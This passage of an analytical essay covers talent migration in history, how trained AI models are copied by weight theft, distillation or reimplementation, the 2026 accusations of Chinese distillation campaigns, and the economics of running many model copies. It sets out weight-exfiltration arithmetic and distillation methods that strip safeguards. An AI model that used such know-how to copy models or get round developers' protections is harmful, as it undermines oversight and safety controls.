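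In the émigré categories, American inventors averaged 149 patents a year per category before 1933 and 287 afterwards. In the comparison categories, the average rose only from 218 to 249. After allowing for influences such as the age of each technology and patenting by foreigners, the economists attribute 75 extra patents per category per year to the émigrés, an increase of 31 percent.

The émigrés might, however, have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly in the United States anyway, so the economists made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when they had no reason to plan an American career. This estimate was higher, at 71 percent. One possible reason is that the émigrés could not choose the most promising fields. American universities accepted biochemists more readily than organic chemists, and the chemical company Du Pont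 rejected Carl Neuberg, the "father" of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he looked too Jewish.

Both percentages are uncertain. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each category already growing at its own rate before 1933, many of the year-by-year estimates were no longer statistically significant, and they accept that their main figures may be too high. The totals also look large for the work of 26 chemists. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 categories would be about 4,500 a year, or somewhat fewer because one patent can belong to several categories. Moser and colleagues do not insist that the professors were responsible for the whole increase. They suggest that the professors were part of a larger movement, and they identify another 34 younger chemists who also went to the United States.

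The increase came mostly from newcomers. American inventors who already held patents in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive, which matches the absence of spillover in Germany. But about 35 percent more inventors entered those fields than expected from the comparison, and three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Patenting rose most among people who worked directly with the émigrés. The 47 inventors who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in the émigrés' fields.

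The émigrés' effect on American patenting grew slowly. Their collaborators became much more active only after 1940, and the estimated effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the original professors were retiring. The émigrés brought their skills with them, but they still had to find jobs, often despite prejudice, and then train people.

An influx of experts does not always help those already in the field. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran of Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. American mathematicians in the same specialities published less after the newcomers arrived, possibly because the two groups were competing for a fixed supply of journal pages and other resources.

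### German specialists after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the victors sought German experts. In July 1945 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff set up Operation Overcast, later renamed Operation Paperclip. At first, most of the specialists came from the V-2 rocket programme, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *World War II*. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) puts the eventual number of specialists at more than 1,600. The operation was officially secret, but newspapers were reporting the arrivals by November 1945, according to Physics Today's *physicists as reparations*. Many of the specialists later worked on American missiles and the space programme.

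The Soviet Union moved experts without asking for their consent. A historian whom Rehman quotes describes Soviet troops rounding up about 3,000 scientists, engineers, craftsmen and other specialists and putting them on trains heading east with their families and belongings. By the late 1940s hundreds of German scientists were working on the Soviet nuclear programme at a secret institute near Sukhumi, in Georgia.

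These accounts establish that governments could move large numbers of experts quickly and put them to work. We can only infer how much the experts sped up either country's programmes. Rehman credits the Paperclip specialists with a leading role in American rocketry, which is plausible, but nobody has an equivalent of the 106 comparison categories to show how American rocketry would have developed without them. The Soviet case is even harder to judge, because the Soviet Union also had Fuchs's information and excellent physicists of its own. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states rarely relied on foreign experts, though immigrants who had settled in a country could be central to its programme, as refugees were to the Manhattan Project.

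### Qian Xuesen

In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born specialist in rockets and jet propulsion, after falsely accusing him of espionage during the anti-communist panic of the early Cold War. Qian had worked at the California Institute of Technology, served on an American government scientific advisory board and gone to Germany to interrogate Wernher von Braun, the V-2's chief designer. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, later called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". After returning to China, Qian founded its ballistic missile and space programmes.

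Rehman uses the case to argue that the United States should compete harder for foreign experts, including AI researchers. Qian's expulsion and later career in China are not in doubt, but the size of the American mistake depends on how much longer China would have taken to develop missiles without him, which neither Kimball nor Rehman can show. A missile programme needs much more than one expert, but someone who knows which problems to tackle first and can train others may save it years of failed attempts. The evidence on the émigré chemists makes this more believable, since they too had much of their effect through the people who followed them into the field.

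### Losing a lead by losing people

Before the war, Germany was the leading scientific country. Scientists at German universities won 27 percent of the Nobel prizes in physics and 42 percent of those in chemistry between 1910 and 1940. Waldinger's research shows that the dismissals did lasting damage to particular departments. But he also cites a quantitative study by Bruce Weinberg which found that they contributed only mildly to Germany losing its lead to the United States, so that loss must have had mostly other causes, though popular accounts often blame the dismissals.

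Talent was therefore slow to build but fairly easy to move. A government could expel in a year scientists its universities had spent decades gathering, and the departments that lost them might not recover within a working lifetime. The country that took them in could gain a great deal, although in American chemistry the full benefit took about twenty years to appear. A country could always lose a lead that rested on such people, even when no rival could copy what they knew.

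The refugees were fleeing persecution, the Paperclip specialists came from a defeated country, and the Soviet Union used force. None of these experts moved simply because an employer made a better offer, as AI companies now do to each other's researchers. What the experts achieved after moving suggests, but does not prove, that a rival could take a lead by recruitment alone. That inference is reasonable where experts are willing to move, but a country or company that treats its experts well has a defence against losing them, which Germany gave up in 1933.

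## How is a trained model copied, and what does the copy contain?

A rival can get a trained model without persuading anyone to move. If it steals or downloads the weights, it has the whole model. If it can only put questions to the model, it can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. If it has only the developer's published research, it can try to build a similar model from scratch.

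### Taking the weights

Engineers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is then a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough for a pocket. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, the transfer takes

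8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds

or about 22 hours. At 10 gigabits a second, an unremarkable speed inside a data centre, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Models of this size exist. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one, Kimi K2, in July 2025, and anyone with enough disk space could download it.

A thief would also have to get past the owner's security, which may take much longer than the transfer. Once a file has leaked, it can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files publicly.

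The copy is exact, and the recipient can check this by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from every byte in the file, with the original's. The British laser builders had no such test for what they had learned, and they discovered the gaps when their laser did not fire.

Running the copy is harder than storing it. The chips have to hold the weights in fast memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, and many more to serve many users. The new owner also needs software that connects the model's parts correctly, though such software is freely available for many designs. A commercial chatbot usually also has parts that are not in the weights, such as a search tool, written instructions and filters for dangerous requests.

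The file also leaves out most of what the developer knew. It does not contain the training code or the training data, although the model may be able to reproduce parts of the data. Nor does it record failed experiments or why the developer chose one design over another. Someone with the weights can see how many layers the network has, but not how versions with more or fewer layers performed.

This is almost the reverse of what happened with the TEA laser. The journal articles explained how the laser worked, but readers could not build a working one from them. A thief who steals a model's weights gets a working model immediately, with hardly any explanation of how it works. The thief can adapt it to new tasks with a little further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. To make a better model, the thief needs their own researchers, data and compute. However, a model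 that is good at programming can help with AI research, so stealing one also gives the thief some of the ability to improve on it.

### Learning from a teacher

Customers who cannot see a model's weights can still distill it by sending it text and training another model on the replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, uses the standard terms "teacher" for the original model and "student" for the model that learns from its outputs.

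A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, that each city's name is one token. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. The student, which is less accurate, gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

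In the original form of distillation, the engineer can see all the teacher's probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to them. The measure of how far apart they are is a loss function. Write p(w) for the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) for the student's. The loss is

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.74. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.38, and no other set of student probabilities would make it lower. Training repeats this for millions or billions of positions in the text, changing the weights slightly each time in the direction that reduces the loss.

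The wrong answers are useful here. An ordinary training text would contain only the word "Canberra", but the teacher's probabilities also tell the student that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne, and that both are far likelier than "banana". Engineers often exaggerate this information with a setting called temperature, T. A model computes a score z(w) for each token before it computes the probabilities, and the temperature divides the scores:

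p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

where the sum runs over every token v. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities for the three cities become roughly 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and the student learns more from the two unlikely ones.

A rival usually can't see the full probabilities, so it uses a simpler method. As Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, it prompts the teacher and uses the answers as training data. If the teacher answers "Canberra", the developer trains the student to give that word a higher probability. The loss for an answer is

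L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer. This is the same loss that developers use for training on human text, so anyone who can train a language model already has the tools. The student loses the information about Sydney, although a developer could recover some of it by asking repeatedly. In a hundred answers, this teacher would name Sydney about eight times.

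Suppose a company wants its student model to write better software. It collects a large set of programming problems, has the teacher solve them, runs the solutions and throws away the ones that don't work. It trains the student on the rest, so the student learns mostly from the teacher's successes. It then tests the student and has the teacher solve more problems of the kind the student still gets wrong. The company can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in training.

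Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable. A student model learns very little about how to do a long calculation from the result alone, but it may learn a good deal from the steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this written reasoning is a prime target for companies that distil without permission, and developers usually hide the full version from customers. A model that reasons in text writes out a surprising amount of its working, which makes it easier to imitate than human experts like Polanyi's, who could not put everything they knew into words. However, the text may not be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

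### What the student gets

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training set. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. Although it had never seen a 3, it had learned from the large network's probabilities for other digits which 2s and 8s looked a little like one.

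With modern language models, the results depend much more on what the student could already do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained several open-weight models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its underlying ability. Adding more answers helped less than starting from a stronger student. This fits the Gillis' idea of absorptive capacity, since a company needs a good model of its own before it can make much use of someone else's.

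Imitation worked better in later work with written reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek's researchers reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent. The researchers also trained the same starting model without R1's solutions, using a long course of reinforcement learning in which it practised on problems and received rewards for correct answers. That version solved only 47 percent. Copying therefore worked better than practice and cost much less. But DeepSeek had to train R1 first, and its researchers thought that going beyond the best existing models would still take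 stronger starting models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

A student model can also pick up traits nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models, so a rival that distils a competitor's model into its own would probably not pick up many traits this way.

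Safety training may also be lost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. This is plausible, because a student model learns from the answers its developer chose to collect, and a developer seeking programming skills has little reason to collect refusals. The developer could still add its own safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not a neutral source, because it competes with the companies it accuses.

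### Rebuilding from published methods

A developer without access to a model's weights or answers may still be able to reproduce it from published papers. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. By August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained a model of the same size from the published description, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own weights in November. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in a day for $672.

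Such work produces a different model. Because its builders used different data and training starts from random numbers, hardly any of its individual weights will match the original's, even if the two models do about equally well on tests. The models will also sometimes fail on different questions. Unlike a thief, the builders end up with their own data and code, and with people who have just been through the whole process.

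GPT-2 was easy to rebuild because the model was small and OpenAI had described its design in enough detail to follow. Companies now publish much less about their best models, and rebuilding one takes far more compute. What they do reveal can still be useful. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed that more computing time for reasoning gave better answers, but it did not explain how to make such a model. DeepSeek published R1, with a description of its method, four months later. Like the states that built nuclear weapons after 1945, DeepSeek knew that it could be done. Staff who change employers can also take unpublished methods with them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how a company got an idea.

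### The accusations against Chinese companies

Developers routinely use distillation to turn a large model into a cheaper one for their customers. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese companies did this to them, and all three treat it as a breach of their terms of service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, connects the practice with export controls, which have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Distillation is one way to save compute, since another company has already trained the teacher model.

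In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and say it has greatly shortened their development times.

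The alleged targets differ by company. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its successor, Kimi K3. Alibaba allegedly wanted software engineering and customer-service dialogue for its Qwen models, while StepFun allegedly wanted coding and the ability to carry out tasks independently. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the charge in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which is odd because OpenAI released it as an open-weight model under a licence that lets people build on it.

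Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. The SCSP, another American think tank, collected them in October 2026 in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It counts at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, based on Anthropic's statements from February and June. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These add up to 45.35 million, more than the SCSP's total, because the SCSP used Anthropic's rounded figure of 16 million for the last three companies together. The SCSP also notes that the figures are Anthropic's own allegations, are minimums, and cover different periods.

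Anthropic has since published much larger numbers in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers activity up to August. The report describes five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges in total, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which no ordinary customer would need. The earlier figure for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June, which overlaps with this period, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

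If the counts are roughly right, somebody was collecting Claude's answers on a very large scale. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of how these companies build models, but a large campaign could still contribute only modestly to the finished model. According to DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model on which it built R1, the first stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Ten billion tokens of stolen answers would be less than a thousandth of that, and even 151 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would be only about 1 percent.

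The amount of data is a poor guide to its value, though. DeepSeek's experiment greatly raised a student model's mathematics score with 800,000 examples. A company that collected tens of millions of good examples could plausibly gain a lot in the later stages of training, where most of the abilities on the agencies' lists are developed. The evidence that DeepSeek itself gained this much is weaker, because 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of what it used in that experiment. It may have collected more from other American companies, or from Anthropic without being detected.

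### A problem with the dates

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a problem with its dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used those eight to train the original R1 or V3.

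DeepSeek kept the names for later versions, which explains part of this. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The May version of R1 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or the previews of Gemini 2.5, and V3.1 could have learned from Grok 4, which was released in July. If the agencies meant the whole model families, most of the list makes sense.

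Counting the later versions does not make the agencies' dates fit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, all later than mid-2025. DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, so it could have made real use of Sonnet 4.5 only in the final V3.2, two months later. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote, or some of the models don't belong on the list. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, though MiniMax published an improved version in December.

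The dates also affect the agencies' most quoted argument, that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure is from the report on the original V3, so any American answers whose cost it left out would have to come from models that existed in 2024, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of the models on the list did not exist then. DeepSeek's researchers had also written that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

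This suggests that whoever compiled the list did not check it carefully against release dates. The general charge against DeepSeek may still be true, but the details for individual models deserve less trust.

### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's first accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked Alibaba about Anthropic's June accusation but had not received a reply, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was a common industry technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

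In July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing from Claude Fable 5, Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a place in Guinness World Records (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable 5, because the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers at the end of training, when a developer can improve a nearly finished model in days. Anthropic did find one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, its most capable models, but that finding does not show how much K3 gained.

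The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The day after the advisory appeared, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign is a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. These replies do not address the figures on accounts, but outsiders cannot check those figures.

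The legal half of the Commerce Ministry's reply has some support outside China. Several experts Shen quotes note that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) cites a Chinese specialist who thinks American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American industry is also divided. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a standard technique with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. In August Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and said openly that it had used distillation throughout training.

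Stealing a file of weights is a crime in most countries, but a developer whose model is distilled may have little more than a breach-of-contract claim against a company in another jurisdiction. The developer therefore has to protect the model's answers itself. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99 percent.

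## What does an owner gain by running many copies?

A developer that keeps its model private can run as many copies as it has chips for. More copies do more work, just as more factories make more disk drives, but the developer can also use extra chips to train a better model before copying it. In *Train once, deploy many*, written for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that a developer that does both will see output grow faster than its stock of chips.

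### Twice the compute, four times the output

Write T for the compute that goes into training a model, I for the compute that goes into running it, and f(T, I) for the output, which might be lines of code of a certain quality. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I, and training affects only how much each unit of I produces:

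f(T, I) = g(T) · I

The other is that an owner can save on training by spending more on inference. If it cuts T by some factor x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by xᶜ:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · xᶜ)

Developers can trade training compute against inference compute in several ways. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or distil a large model into a small one. Both methods use more compute in training and less for each later answer. Developers can also use less compute in training and let the model reason at greater length, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The number c describes how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to perform as well if c is 1, and about three times as much if c is 0.5.

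The exchange works for any x, so let x equal T. Then T/x is 1, and

f(T, I) = f(1, I · Tᶜ) = g(1) · I · Tᶜ

The last step uses the assumption about copies. Since g(1) is a fixed number, output is proportional to I · Tᶜ.

Suppose c is 1. If a company doubles either its training compute or the compute it uses to run the model, output doubles. If it doubles both, it uses twice the compute and gets four times the output. With c at 0.5, doubling both would give 2.8 times the output, and any c above zero gives more than double. Under the formula, the best share of a fixed compute total to spend on training is half when c is 1 and a third when c is 0.5.

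This has the same structure as Romer's disk drive example, with training in place of design. But Romer's firm had to pay engineers to design the drives and workers to produce them, while an AI developer can use the same chips to train a model one month and run copies of it the next.

Erdil and Besiroglu caution that the formula has limits. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, but with a lot of uncertainty. The trade-off between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so no amount of extra reasoning will make up for very poor training. An owner that keeps T and I in rough proportion avoids this problem because it never has to replace nearly all of one with the other. Even then, the increasing returns must stop eventually. If c is 1, each doubling of T halves the operations needed for a given piece of work. A separate Epoch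 AI estimate suggests that GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and 40 doublings would bring that below one operation, which is impossible. In practice, the returns would probably end much sooner, when the model does the job about as well as anyone could want.

The formula also measures output rather than income, and it holds prices fixed, although they have fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of an owner's service fell that fast, the owner would have to sell 13 times as much every year to keep its revenue level. An owner that uses the copies for its own research avoids this problem because it doesn't have to sell what they produce.

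### Counting the copies

Erdil and Besiroglu note that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes a few dozen. If training uses 30,000 chips and each instance needs 30, the same chips can run 1,000 instances once training ends. Other numbers within those ranges give between a few hundred and a few thousand instances.

A thousand instances is a modest workforce, but each instance can serve many tasks at once. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and a single reading can serve many conversations. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures how many coding agents a system of chips can support. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor.) Adding agents raises the system's total output but slows each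 agent down, so the number it can support depends on how long users will wait. The tests of one Chinese model set targets from 20 to 180 tokens a second per agent. Each agent also needs memory for the record of its work, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. If each of the thousand instances could handle 50 agents at an acceptable speed, a hypothetical but not unreasonable number, the training chips would support 50,000 agents.

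In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match. OpenAI seemed to have chips equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running models. From this and the number of messages people send to ChatGPT, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Converting tokens into workers was harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

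Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which compares the chips' computing power with a guess at the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. These estimates apply only to tasks the models can already do, so they do not mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. But the copies are cheap for those tasks. An hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from an engineer would cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

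Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the chips and data centres companies were building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. At that scale, an owner's gain depends less on how many copies it can run than on whether later copies add as much as the first.

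### When another copy adds less

Twice as many copies can do nearly twice as much when the jobs are separate, such as answering a million customers or fixing bugs in a thousand unrelated programs. But on a research problem, the copies may all try the same approach, because they have learned exactly the same things and are likely to produce the same ideas first. An owner can add some variety by giving them different instructions, and models generate text partly at random, but a thousand copies will probably still vary less than a thousand people who trained in different places.

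Growth economists account for duplicated work by raising research effort to a power λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means researchers never repeat each other's work, while at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this exponent in a model of AI research, but the data are not enough to estimate λ separately from how quickly ideas get harder to find.

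Copies also tend to share mistakes. If five reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they are copies with exactly the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in five, and the last four reviews will waste compute. Real copies should fall somewhere between these rates because their answers vary randomly. An owner that wants a second opinion may do better with another developer's model, which has different weights and so fails on somewhat different questions.

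Many weaker researchers may also never match one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that the usual growth model measures research effort as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds that implausible. In an interview for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho similarly argued that a trillion copies of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would not produce unlimited progress in AI.

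The economist Phil Trammell, the guest in that interview, thinks there is a hard limit even when the researchers are good. A company that sends more engineers to improve an assembly line will find improvements faster, but there is a ceiling on what any number of engineers can achieve in five minutes. Trammell blames slow communication between human brains, which makes it difficult to divide a large project among people who each have only a faint idea of the whole. AI could loosen this limit, because an owner with more compute could build a larger model that handles the whole project instead of dividing it among more workers. If so, estimates based on human teams may be too pessimistic about AI.

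Other limits come from the work that copies cannot do. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, discussed this in a 2026 post about how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. If coding took half of a team's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant, free coding can at most double the team's output, by letting everyone spend all their time on the other half. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's conclusions.) Steps that must happen in order also limit what extra copies can add. If a team needs the result of a two-month training run before it can plan the next one, even a million extra copies would have to wait for that result.

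Tadepalli's model gives a more general version. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited copies, research can speed up by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, σ is 0 and automating half of them gives a maximum of 2, which is Kwa's result. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90 percent. So an owner who already has many copies may gain more from making the model able to do one more kind of task than from doubling the number of copies.

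Tadepalli used the model to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. Research kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which many people consider the most serious limit on research by copies.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers usually have more ideas than they have the chips to test. Inference Magazine argues that copies of an AI model doing research would have to compete with experiments for compute. It cites an interview in which Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that the company's Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. The magazine also argues that if chips were idle for lack of ideas, a sensible laboratory would already have hired more researchers,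 since a cluster of chips for experiments costs billions of dollars and a researcher costs from a few hundred thousand to a few million a year.

The magazine concludes that a laboratory should run "zero copies" of an AI researcher whose ideas are as good as those of its best people. Each chip used to run a copy is unavailable for an experiment that would have tested an equally good idea.

Company accounts support the claim that experiments use a lot of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6 percent of this. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Inference Magazine had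 guessed that training the next model takes two or three times as much compute as experiments do, so experiments probably use a larger share of compute than its argument assumed.

Running some copies still seems better than running none. By Douglas's estimate, taking a tenth of the chips away from experiments would slow research by about 7 percent. The laboratory would gain overall if the copies it ran on those chips made the remaining experiments 8 percent more useful. Besides thinking of new ideas, the copies could find a bug before an experiment starts, work out that a smaller test would answer the question, or stop a hopeless run early. Copies no better than the best human researcher could still help in these ways, because the best researchers do not have time to check every experiment themselves.

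The magazine accepts a version of this reply. Predicting an experiment's result takes no experimental compute, so a model much better than people at choosing experiments could greatly increase research output with the same chips. But the magazine questions whether there is much room for improvement. Methods that help a small model sometimes harm a large one, and very able people with decades of experience already make these decisions. They may be nearly as good as anyone can be with such poor information.

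Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute can replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold, an elasticity of 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means that compute and researchers can largely replace each other, so extra copies would keep adding to progress even with a fixed number of chips for experiments.

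But models were also growing, so an experiment near the frontier took vastly more compute in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, counting frontier-size experiments instead of raw compute. The elasticity fell to about zero, which means that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing extra. The same 27 observations thus support both sides of the argument, depending on whether one counts raw compute or frontier-size experiments.

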